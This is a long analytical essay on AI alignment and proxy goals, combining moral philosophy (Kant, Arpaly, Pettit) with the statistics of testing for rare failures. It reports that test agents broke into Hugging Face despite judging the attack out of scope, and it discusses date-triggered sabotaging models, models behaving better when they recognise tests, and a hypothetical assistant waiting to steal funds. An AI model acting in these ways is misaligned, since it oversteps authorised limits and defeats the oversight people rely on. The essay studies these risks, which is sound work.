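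An audit that finds nothing is only modest evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and that someone checks every guess and throws out the wrong ones. If the audit would find a hidden behaviour 58% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5%. For the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that rate, finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 8%. These success rates may also be too optimistic for ordinary models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely.

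### When there may be no single goal

With enough copies and better tools, engineers might learn everything a network would do and still be unable to say what its goal is. Suppose a copy of a maze-runner uses blue doors in bright corridors, goes to red buckets in dim ones, and ignores both if the floor is wet. It wouldn't be accurate to say that it seeks doors or that it seeks red objects. A complicated goal could fit every case, but it would be little more than a list of what the system does.

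The strange drives that Carlsmith finds plausible may form a tangle of this kind. But he argues that a tangle of mechanisms doesn't by itself make a system alien, because human behaviour also comes from one. He would compare the overall pattern of behaviour instead. On this approach, two systems that work very differently inside can share a goal, provided they behave alike across a wide enough range of situations.

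That range has to include situations the system will never actually meet, or the approach would treat seeking doors and seeking red objects as one goal. It must also include changes in what people want, since those changes distinguish a system that seeks doors because its designers want it to from one that seeks doors for their own sake. Most of what people would ordinarily call differences between goals shows up somewhere in this wider range.

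Even a complete account of how a network behaves now leaves out how further training would change it. Two maze-runners might respond identically to every possible maze and still store what they have learned in different ways. After the same ten lessons with green doors, one might start using doors of any colour while the other used only red and green ones. An engineer could discover this by retraining copies of both, but the result would depend on the lessons she chose as well as on the networks, so it might not reveal a goal that either system had all along.

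## Whether a divergence that never happens does any harm

Suppose everyone knows that the red-door system will never encounter a blue door or a red object that isn't a door. It still has the wrong goal, but the expected harm from that goal is zero. Anyone who still objects to the system must base the objection on something other than what will happen.

Philosophers have long argued about similar cases involving people. A person can do the right thing every time for a reason unrelated to its being right, or treat someone well every time while remaining free to stop. Many people feel that something is missing in both cases.

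### The honest shopkeeper

In 1785, Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but Kant denies that his action has moral worth, which is roughly the credit a person deserves for acting rightly. Barbara Herman defended this verdict in an influential 1981 article. According to Pomona College course notes on the article, she objects that the shopkeeper's motive doesn't reliably produce right actions, since he would cheat if he could get away with it. She thinks sympathy is unreliable too, because a sympathetic person will want to help someone struggling with a heavy box even if it is full of things stolen from a museum. Herman concludes that an action has moral worth only if the person acts from an interest in its being right.

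If the only objection were unreliability, it wouldn't apply to the red-door system, because in these buildings seeking red always leads to a door.

In *Moral Worth* (2002), Arpaly imagines a world where an invisible hand makes the profit motive reliably produce right actions. A shopkeeper there who charges fair prices for profit still seems to act rightly by accident, just as someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal reads a fine book by accident. His conduct seems accidental because his reason for charging fair prices has nothing to do with what makes them right. On Arpaly's account, people deserve praise for a right action when they do it for the reasons that make it right.

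The red-door system does what its designers want because painters made the doors in its buildings red. If the designers want it to reach doors so that it can deliver parcels, the doors' colour has nothing to do with why reaching them is useful. This is probably the best explanation of what seems wrong with the system, and it applies even if the system never encounters a blue door.

### What a person would have done elsewhere

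Arpaly's view doesn't count every hypothetical failure against a person. Markovits (2010) defends a similar account in *Acting for the Right Reasons*. Isserow (2019) cites Markovits's case of a dog-lover who risks her life to save a group of strangers in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*. The dog-lover would have saved her dog instead if it had been in danger, but that is no reason to withhold praise for saving the strangers.

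Arpaly thinks deeper moral concern earns more praise. Someone who would keep helping others through a severe depression deserves more praise than someone who helps only while life is going well. But the second person still deserves some, and Arpaly treats steadiness as a sign of deep concern rather than as valuable in itself.

Isserow explains why some hypothetical failures seem damning and others don't. She imagines diving into dangerous rapids to save her poodle. It seems irrelevant that she wouldn't have jumped in for a heavier dog. But if she wouldn't have jumped in without an audience, she seems to deserve no credit, because this suggests she was after applause even in the actual rescue.

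The same distinction applies to maze-runners. A system that seeks doors but would give up if the corridor were twice as long is like the missing Great Dane, because it still heads for the door in the mazes it actually runs. The red-door system's failure at a blue door is more like the missing audience, because it shows that the system goes by colour even when it arrives at a door. If this is a fault, the system already has it in every maze it runs. Neither practical nor full alignment captures this.

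Deserving credit is also different from being aligned. Arpaly describes Ron, an extremist who is himself Jewish and believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is Jewish. He would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. Arpaly gives him no credit, since Tamara's ethnicity isn't what makes killing her wrong. The well-meaning but mistaken maze-runner resembles Ron. It passes Christiano's test of intent alignment, but by Arpaly's standard it would deserve no credit.

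Philosophers disagree about when people deserve credit for doing the right thing. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, describe one camp that requires people to act because the action is right, and another that requires them to act because of the features that make it right. Critics object that the second camp also gives credit for actions that are right only by accident. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, defends it against this objection, while Fearnley would add a condition about what the person would have done in other circumstances. Neither camp would give the red-door system credit, because it responds only to colour.

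### Luck in one's circumstances

The red-door system is also lucky in where it is used, and people can be lucky in their circumstances too. Sorensen (2014), in *Counterfactual Situations and Moral Worth*, considers Oskar Schindler, the businessman who saved hundreds of Jewish workers from the Nazis. If he had been born in another era, he would probably never have had the chance, and nobody would have known what he was capable of.

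Sorensen asks how much a person's moral worth depends on what they would have done in other situations. At one extreme, only the actual situation counts, and at the other, only hypothetical ones do, much as a driving test under standard conditions may be a better measure of a driver than one day on the road. Sorensen thinks both count, but the actual situation counts more than any other single one. Far-fetched situations hardly count at all, since even Mother Teresa is a torturer in some remote possible world, and this doesn't distinguish her from anyone else.

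If we judge the red-door system only by its actual situation, it does as well as on the test of practical alignment. It would probably score a little lower under Sorensen's approach, because a blue door is hardly far-fetched. But how far-fetched it is depends on the surroundings. Suppose one copy of the system works in a city where people paint their doors many colours, but happens to meet only red ones. An identical copy works on a remote base where the builders had only red paint. The first copy could easily have met a blue door and the second could not, so the first scores lower, even though the two are identical and have equally good records. Counting nearby situations was supposed to correct for luck in circumstances, but the score still depends partly on that luck.

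### Whether missing credit is a harm

Even if the red-door system deserves no credit, that doesn't mean anyone is worse off. Arpaly separates how desirable an action is from how much praise the person deserves for it. The shopkeeper's customers pay fair prices whatever his motive, and the red-door system's parcels reach the right people.

It is also doubtful whether praise and blame apply to a simple maze-runner at all. Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. She thinks he deserves praise if he is responding to Jim as a person. If he acted only from something like the instinct that makes people favour animals with big eyes, he wouldn't be acting for a reason and would deserve none. A simple network's attraction to red is much closer to that instinct. A more capable system might act for reasons, and it would then make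 sense to ask whether it deserves credit, but a lack of merit in the system would still not harm its users.

The debate about moral worth therefore gives a good reason not to use "aligned" as praise for the red-door system, but it doesn't show that the system harms anyone.

### The kindly master

Political philosophy offers a better candidate for a harm. The republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, holds that a slave is unfree even if his master is kind and never interferes with him. Pettit (2026) defends a modern version in *Domination and Subordination*. He defines one agent as dominating another in a choice if it can interfere more or less at will, for example by removing an option, penalizing it, or lying about it. An employer who could fire workers for their political opinions may still let them speak freely at election time. Pettit says these workers have latitude but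 not liberty, because they speak with the employer's permission.

Pettit also thinks people can be dominated without knowing it. Someone who learns years later that another person had this sort of power over them can see that they were in a bad position at the time, even if nothing happened and they felt nothing. If Pettit is right, the mere possibility of interference can leave someone worse off.

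His book *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) extends the idea to love, honesty and respect. In Pettit's later summary, *Restating the claims* (2018), an honest person must tell the truth and also be disposed to tell it if circumstances were different, even in very unlikely ways. Similarly, a person who loves you would go on caring for you even if you had a name they disliked. This is a reason to object to Carlsmith's "schmonesty", which departs from honesty only in certain cases. If those cases never arise, the people who rely on a schmonest system hear the truth every time, but on Pettit's account they don't enjoy the good of honesty.

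Pettit's reason for caring about such unlikely cases limits the scope of his argument. We want good outcomes to be probable when they depend on nature, which is why people get vaccinated. When outcomes depend on another person's will, we also want security against that person's weakness, whims and hostility, which is why we are glad of the law's protection even among people who wish us well.

The red-door system's failures depend on paint, so they are the same kind of hazard as a virus. The system has no power over anyone's choices. Even if it did, it couldn't know that, and Pettit says an agent can dominate only if it is aware of its power. By his reasoning, the system's users should want the probability of a divergence to be low, and here it is zero.

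### Power and goals in more capable systems

A more capable system might have something enough like a will for Pettit's argument to apply. But domination depends on how much power an agent has, not on whether it has the right goal. An AI system that controlled all of a company's payments, understood its position, and couldn't be overruled would be in the master's position even if its goal were exactly the intended one. The invoice assistant that waits for a chance to empty the accounts is not in that position, because two people check every payment. So the argument counts more against a well-meaning system with unchecked power than against a badly motivated one under firm control. That may be a sensible priority, but the argument doesn't show what is wrong with having a proxy.

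Pettit's account of honesty does distinguish between goals, since it concerns what the other party is disposed to do. But he says that goods like honesty are valuable only given the relationships they serve, much as keeping a promise is good only if someone has made it. Nobody has that kind of relationship with a maze-runner, but a woman who has confided in an AI companion for years may believe she has one with it. If she found out that the companion would have lied to her in other circumstances, she could reasonably feel that she had received less than she thought, even if it had never lied to her. How much she had lost would depend on whether an AI system can really have such a relationship, which Pettit's argument about people doesn't settle.

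The argument applies more easily to the people behind a system. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) treats domination as one party using its power to shape another's conduct for its own ends, as when people deliberately spread misinformation in political campaigns. It warns that as AI systems mediate more of the relationships between people, dependence on those systems makes people vulnerable to domination. *Digital Domination* (2025), which argues for applying republican ideas of liberty to AI, points out that a slave will probably adjust his behaviour to suit his master because he expects the master to step in otherwise. The master then controls him without interfering. Because this actually affects the slave's life, even someone who doubts that mere possibilities can do harm can object to it.

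Suppose an office uses the date-triggered coding model, and a former developer who knows about the trigger can still send it prompts. The developer is decent and never will, so no divergence occurs. But the office's security depends on the developer's goodwill, so on Pettit's account the developer dominates the people who work there. If the office runs the same model on an isolated computer that the developer can't reach, the domination ends.

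### If the loss depends on the odds

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that the power to interfere reduces freedom only through the chance that someone will use it. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* explains that, on their view, how free people are at a given time depends partly on how likely they are to suffer interference later. According to Carter, quoted in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, the problem with domination is that people subject to it are always more likely to suffer constraints, other things being equal. On this view, the office loses some freedom if there is a 1% chance that the developer will use the trigger, less if the chance is 0.1%, and none if it is zero.

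Critics of Pettit add that if the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, nobody could ever be free, because a mugger or a rogue police officer could interfere with anyone. This resembles the complaint that full alignment gives an asteroid the same standing as a tin of paint. Pettit replies that people need only enough protection to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and that social norms can sometimes provide it. Harbour (2012), in *Non-Domination and Pure Negative Liberty*, thinks that Pettit faces a dilemma because of his reply to Carter and Kramer. One way out is to concede that domination doesn't limit people's freedom if they regard it as consistent with their own best interests. If Pettit did so, people who welcomed a powerful AI system's control over their affairs might lose no freedom by it.

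Niko Kolodny rejects Pettit's emphasis on domination for a different reason. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks the more serious wrong is subordination, being beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Only individual human beings can be related in this way, and Kolodny says it would be "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person below a collective body. Ranking someone below a maze-runner or a language model would presumably be a similar mistake. The people involved must also be aware of the subordination, as when the weaker party submits or the stronger one openly welcomes the inequality. An office that knows nothing about the developer's power is therefore not subordinate to the developer, although Pettit would say that the developer dominates it.

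All three views imply that the red-door system's divergence does no harm, because its failures don't depend on anyone's will, the chance of a failure is zero, and the system isn't a person who could rank above anybody. The views disagree about the developer who could trigger a failure but never will. Pettit's view seems stronger there as long as the developer can change their mind, because it is then hard to see how anyone could know that the probability of a failure is exactly zero.

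### What people pay in the meantime

A proxy can also be a burden without ever diverging from the intended goal, for example because people have to keep checking that it won't. Suppose that in ten of a company's 40 buildings, all the doors are red and nothing else is. If someone spends half an hour a month checking each of those ten for new paint and stray red objects, that takes 60 hours a year. A system that sought doors wouldn't need these checks.

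The restrictions also affect the people who use the buildings. They can't paint the office door green or hang a red coat in the corridor, and they need fire extinguishers that aren't red. They are adjusting their behaviour to suit the system, a little like the slave in the republican argument, except that they are working around a machine's limits and not trying to please a master. This is still a nuisance, and it could be dangerous if someone has trouble finding an extinguisher that isn't red.

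The company also can't move the system to the other 30 buildings, or sell it to a neighbour with blue doors, without retraining it. If the seller described it as a system that finds doors, the company paid for something more versatile than it got, even if it never tries to use the system elsewhere.

Preventing a failure can itself be a burden, as it was when airlines had to switch off the Boeing 787's power and when NASA had to plan shuttle flights around the New Year.

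We can test how much of the intuition against the red-door system comes from these drawbacks by imagining a case without them. The system works in a sealed station where every door is red and nothing else is. The builders chose the paint because they liked it, and nobody wants to change it or has to inspect it. Everyone involved knows that the system seeks red. It is too specialized to be worth moving, and the operators will scrap it along with the station.

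Most of the objection seems to disappear. Any remaining unease may come partly from experience. Real shopkeepers do get chances to cheat and real doors do get repainted, so it is hard to keep in mind that the probability here is zero. Arpaly is still right that the system reaches doors for a reason that has nothing to do with why anyone wants it to reach them. That is a reason not to say that the system has the intended goal, but it makes nobody in the station worse off.

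## How much testing can show about situations not yet met

Everyone in the sealed station knew that every door was red, but people deciding whether to use an AI system rarely know that much about the inputs it will meet. They have test results and a rough idea of where the system will be used. The system may be aligned on its deployment inputs even if no one has enough evidence to say so in advance.

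### Being aligned and being known to be aligned

Suppose a company has a secret, final list of the buildings its maze-runner will enter next year. The system seeks red objects. In the listed buildings, every door happens to be red and nothing else is, so the system is practically aligned for the year. A manager who hasn't seen the list can't know this, so if she calls the system aligned, she is right only by luck. Her ignorance doesn't change how the system will behave, but it leaves her without good grounds for using it.

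Reliability engineers make a similar distinction. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* separates the "aleatory" probability that a system will fail dangerously, which is generally unknown, from the "epistemic" probability, which reflects what an assessor can know from the evidence and is the one assessors have to work with.

One might reply that the word "aligned" already covers both. If a driver overtakes on a blind bend and nothing is coming, people still say it wasn't safe, because for all the driver knew, something might have been. Similarly, calling a system aligned could be a claim about every situation that, for all we know, it might meet. That set is larger than the set of deployment inputs, but usually much smaller than the set of physically possible ones. The manager would have to consider blue doors but could ignore the asteroid in Indiana.

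This view fits the way people talk when they have a decision to make, but as a definition it has odd results. If an inspector opens the envelope and checks every building, the system becomes aligned, although neither it nor the buildings have changed. A colleague who hasn't read her report could truthfully say that the same system is not aligned. It would also make little sense to say "the system may be aligned, but nobody has checked", because not having checked would make it unaligned. Yet that sentence is sensible, and people who test AI systems need to be able to say it. The view works better as a rule that a system should be called aligned only if the evidence covers every situation that, as far as anyone knows, it might meet.

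### From clean tests to a million uses

How much evidence that takes depends partly on simple arithmetic. Assume that the kinds of input stay fixed, so that tests and uses come from the same mix of situations, and that each is independent of the others. Let p be the chance that a single use brings a divergence and the system follows its proxy. The chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one divergence is

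1 − (1 − p)^n

If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of diverging on each use and people use it a million times, the chance of at least one divergence is about 63%. The average is one divergence per million uses, but about 37% of such runs have none and others have several. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the same example in a footnote, but approximates the probability by multiplying the number of uses by the chance per use, which would make it 100%. That approximation works only when the product is small. A million uses is also not very many. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*), so a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur there about 2,500 times daily.

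In practice, nobody knows p. Testers know only that they ran N tests and saw no divergence. They can then ask how large p could be before a clean record became surprising. If "surprising" means that it would happen only 5% of the time, the limit is the value of p for which

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives N × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

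| Clean tests | Largest p compatible with them at 95% confidence | Average divergences in a million uses at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.001 |

The middle column gives upper limits on p, not estimates of it. After 10,000 clean tests, p may well be zero, as it is for the red-door system in its own buildings, but we can hardly distinguish zero from one in a million with that many tests. Suppose an inspector thinks it equally likely that a maze-runner never diverges and that it diverges, on average, once in a million runs. After 10,000 clean runs, her confidence that it never diverges should rise from 50% to about 50.25%. After 3 million, it should be about 95%.

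One test aimed at a suspected weakness can reveal as much as millions of representative tests, but only if someone suspects the right weakness. For example, a tester who suspects that a system goes wrong around blue doors could put one in a laboratory maze. If wet floors cause the problem instead, that test won't detect it.

No finite number of clean tests brings the upper limit on the failure rate down to zero. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that finite observations can't in general certify an alignment property over an open-ended range of inputs. He adds that such results concern the worst case and don't rule out success with narrow, restricted systems. If a maze-runner could only ever face 500 different mazes, testers could try it on all of them.

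### What engineers concluded about critical software

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered software whose failure could have very serious consequences. Their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), explains that they wrote the paper in response to a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running side by side.

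Littlewood and Strigini also looked for other ways to validate extreme reliability in systems that depend on complex software. Programmers can extrapolate from how failures become rarer as they fix bugs, calculate the reliability of the whole system from the reliability of its parts, or argue from good engineering practice. Combining this evidence justifies stronger claims than any one source alone, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the gain is too small, and that engineers would have to accept that nobody could validate such extreme reliability in these systems.

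Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, reached much the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one version can still work when another fails. If the versions fail independently, two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in 10 billion hours. But if just 1% of one program's failures are also failures of the other, they would fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Similarly, a second maze-runner is no use as a check on the first if both have learned to seek red.

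Strigini and Fenton (1996) wrote in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety* that it was still impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software went into operation. The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software. However, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the 2010 edition acknowledges that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

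Critical software can meet a limit of one failure in a billion hours even if nobody can show that it does. Likewise, an AI system's proxy can be harmless without anyone being able to show it.

### Forecasting behaviour from near misses

The rule of three treats each test as a pass or a fail, but a model that passes may still have had some chance of failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refused a dangerous request might have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these chances to predict failures.

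They call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They measure it for a few hundred queries, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. Then they look at the most dangerous queries and estimate how the danger of the worst one grows as the number of queries increases. Each elicitation probability p becomes a score,

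ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory suggests that, among the riskiest queries, this score should rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, from −8 to −6. If it shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 32,000, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 2,400. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries would probably have seen nothing wrong.

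With different probabilities for different queries, the chance of at least one failure becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

which is the earlier formula with a separate p for each use.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates lead developers to think a system is safer than it is.

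Jones and colleagues also tried the method on behaviour closer to a learned proxy. They gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. On average, the forecast for the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 0.05. It was off by 0.14 on questions where no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one. These are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. The researchers caution that answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in more open-ended situations.

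Their forecasts reached at most a thousand times beyond the test set, but going from a thousand tests to a billion uses is a factor of a million. They also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source. The method depends on near misses because it extends a trend in elicitation probabilities. For the red-door system, the probability of ignoring the door could be zero in every maze it has run and one in the first maze with a blue door, so there would be no trend to extend. The same is true of a model that sabotages code only when the year is 2024.

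### Measuring what is too rare to see

Other researchers try to measure very small probabilities directly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how often a randomly drawn input would make a small model produce one particular word or word fragment. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling, which draws samples from a source where the event is common and then corrects for that bias, worked best. Suppose an event happens once in a million ordinary samples but once in ten from a biased source. If the biased source makes each such sample 100,000 times as likely as it should be, each hit counts for 1/100,000. The average is 0.1 × 1/100,000, or one in a million, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate it.

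The models had only one, two or four layers, far fewer than commercial systems. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, still used models of this size two years later. They point out that for the rarest outputs, a search through possible inputs often finds no trigger and so gives an estimate of zero, which is especially misleading for anyone checking for divergences. They instead search the model's activations, which, unlike text, can vary smoothly. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, also thinks that examining a model's internals is more promising than studying its behaviour alone. His example is a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

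Researchers have made faster progress on rare answers to a fixed question. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without using tricks to bypass the training. Among these models, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74.0%. They could estimate the underlying probabilities of harmful answers with a tenth to a twentieth of the usual number of samples by altering the model's activations to make harm more likely and then correcting for the change.

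In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. They adjusted a model's parameters to make a chosen event common, then corrected the estimate for the change. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even including the computation used for the adjustment. Their larger model had about 2.6 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues, whose method needs no extra training, still describe the field as "at an early stage".

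These results are weaker evidence about learned proxies than they appear. How often inputs make a proxy diverge from the intended goal matters most, but Yang and colleagues hold the input fixed and measure variation in the answers. Their method could estimate very accurately how often a model goes wrong in one maze without showing how it would do in the next. All these methods also need someone to specify the unwanted event in advance, which is hard if nobody yet knows what the proxy is.

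### When tests don't resemble use

The discussion so far has assumed that the tests are a fair sample of the uses. Often they aren't, even when the uses don't change, because people write tests about the problems they can think of and in their own words. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

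In an earlier essay in his series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith points out that developers can't yet observe how a system would behave if it were much more intelligent, or if someone had really cured cancer. They may have only a few examples of tasks that take months. They also can't safely test the situations that matter most, since finding out whether a system would take a real chance to seize power would require giving it one. Developers therefore have to train and test on safe inputs, and the system then has to behave well on dangerous ones the first time, which Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes."

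A test that looks safe may not be. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes one agent as reasoning that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that its peers were taking part and it should continue. METR, which evaluates AI systems, called the episode a misalignment incident.

A capable system may also recognize that it is being tested. Großmann describes an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts about how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that awareness of testing can make a model look safer than it is. He also cites evidence that monitoring becomes less reliable when AI agents know someone is watching.

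How much a clean test record shows depends on how often the system recognizes a test. Suppose a system with a wrong goal recognizes 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Out of 10,000 clean tests, only about 1,000 provide evidence, so the limit on p rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the system recognizes every test, its clean record sets no limit, and more tests of the same kind won't help because it will recognize those too. This concern applies most clearly to the invoice assistant whose goal is to get the company's money, rather than to the red-door system.

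### Good behaviour that carries over

People constantly trust others in situations they have never tested. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had one. He also notes that engineers got the moon landing right on the first attempt that mattered. In both cases, the confidence came from understanding the person or the machine rather than from millions of trials.

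Developers can study an AI system far more thoroughly than anyone can study a friend. They can quickly run it on a wide range of safe inputs, change one detail at a time when something looks wrong, and see how each round of training alters its behaviour. Carlsmith thinks this could support a science of AI behaviour, with theories that predict what a system will do in new conditions.

Current models already provide some encouraging evidence. In his later essay, Carlsmith argues that fairly basic training has given them good habits that carry over reasonably well to inputs at least somewhat unlike those in training. He complains that people worried about alignment treat bad episodes as evidence that the problem is hard, but don't treat the absence of more such episodes as evidence that it is easy.

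He is right about this, and it is a reason to be more optimistic than the rule of three alone would justify, since the rule uses only one system's test results and leaves out what people know about similar systems. But the relevant sample is small. If the question is whether good behaviour will survive a move to a new kind of situation, each kind counts once, however many prompts it contains. Suppose developers have moved their models into 20 new kinds of situation and all went well. At 95% confidence, the chance of trouble with the next kind could still be as high as 14%. Even that figure assumes that the next kind is no more different from training than the first 20 were, and that there have been no failures so far, whereas the real record includes the break-in at Hugging Face.

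Carlsmith calls casual comfort about alignment premature and thinks that strange motives make it harder to predict how a system will behave in a new case. He says it would be extremely dangerous to rely on a smarter-than-human system with strange drives to turn down chances to take power. Cases where a model has behaved well give people reason to expect ordinary competence and decency from it in an unfamiliar office. They are much weaker evidence about a system that has something to gain by behaving well until it gets a real chance to take power.

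### How much a divergence costs

Whether 10,000 clean tests are enough depends on what a divergence would cost. Suppose a company will use a system n times, each divergence costs h, and the company can accept a total loss of L on average. It then needs p to be no more than L/(n × h). By the rule of three, the number of clean tests it needs is about

N = 3 × n × h / L

Suppose a system will be used a million times and the acceptable loss is $300. If a divergence sends a maze-runner on a detour that costs $1, 10,000 clean tests are enough. If a divergence lets an invoice assistant take $1 million, the company needs 10 billion. If the company limits payments so that no divergence can cost more than $100, it needs only a million. Reducing the harm from each divergence therefore lowers the expected loss as much as making divergences proportionally rarer, and is often far easier to verify.

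Großmann accepts that approximate alignment is good enough for many applications. But he warns that a failure can spread if systems copy themselves or influence each other, so h may be much larger than the harm from one isolated mistake.

Average losses are also a poor guide when a single divergence would be a disaster. Suppose a company wants the chance of even one divergence in a million uses to be below 1 in 1,000. Then p, the chance of divergence per use, must be about one in a billion, which takes 3 billion clean tests to show at 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes 6.9 billion, so extra confidence requires relatively few additional tests compared with a smaller p. But these figures hold only if the tests resemble the uses. If there is a 1% chance that the tests leave out a kind of input on which the system would cause a disaster, running more of the same tests does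 not reduce that chance.

Which way an estimate should err also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Parulekar and Liu compared a method that tends to overestimate rare failures with one that is less biased. The less biased method often did better when they penalized errors in both directions about equally, but the other could do better when they penalized underestimates much more heavily. They suggest that people checking for catastrophic risks may prefer estimates that are too high, while people who would waste a lot of effort on false alarms may want the less biased method. An inspector of maze-runners probably belongs in the latter group, because if she underestimates the risk of a blue door, someone has to retrieve the machine from a bucket, but if she overestimates it, she may reject a useful machine.

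## Why the situations a system meets do not stay fixed

Test results are a guide to a system's future behavior only while it keeps receiving roughly the same mix of inputs. The red-door system's perfect record also depends on this, because we stipulated that only the doors are red and that they stay red. In practice, deployment inputs move outside the range developers assumed for several reasons, some of which result from the system's own use.

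### Users who look for the gaps

Suppose the red-door system delivers parcels to office doors. An employee who is tired of walking to the door sees the system stop at a visitor's red umbrella. She puts a red folder on the floor by her desk, and her parcels start arriving there. She tells her neighbours, and within a week there are red folders all over the building. The proxy used to diverge from the intended goal only rarely, but now it does so every day because someone found the divergence useful, even though nobody repainted a door or set out to break anything.

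Searching also makes rare inputs easy to find. Suppose a language model misbehaves only when a prompt has one particular combination of 20 features, each either present or absent. About one random prompt in a million has that combination, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. But if each correct feature makes the model's answers slightly odder, a user can test the features one at a time and find the combination in about 20 attempts. The user can then post the prompt online, and the failure will happen as often as people choose to copy it.

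As Carlsmith notes, developers still find it very hard to make models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's training), even though the models can behave well and developers can tell when they don't.

### New jobs and new tools

People reuse systems that work, so a company whose maze-runner has delivered parcels for a year will want to send it to other buildings or fit it with an arm to fetch things. Another building might have blue doors, which would change what the system sees. An arm would let it do new things even in the old buildings. For example, it might chip a flake of red paint off the nearest door and carry it around, and then it would never need to go to a door again.

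Carlsmith distinguishes between giving an existing system new options and making the system more capable, which he expects to change it in deeper and less predictable ways. He compares giving a very nice person the chance to kill you and steal your money with giving the same person an intelligence-enhancing drug and then that chance. He argues that developers should try not to increase a system's capability and give it new options at the same time.

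### Systems that change their own inputs

A system can also change its inputs just by doing its job. If the red-door system bumps into each door it reaches and scrapes off a little paint, the doors will eventually be bare metal. The more often people use it, the sooner this happens.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study changes of this kind, in which an algorithm's own behaviour alters the inputs it receives. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts readers' clicks. The system can change who its readers are. For example, inflammatory articles can attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. It can also change what a particular reader likes. Either change may make clicks easier to predict, so the score can rise even if the system is no better at predicting the tastes of its original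 readers.

Some predictions change what they predict. A driver who gets a collision warning brakes, so the warning prevents the crash it forecast. If the owner of an asset publicly predicts that its price will rise, people may buy it and make the prediction come true. Krueger and colleagues don't consider such effects bad in themselves. The designers of a collision warning intend it to change what happens, but the designers of a news service don't intend it to make readers more predictable.

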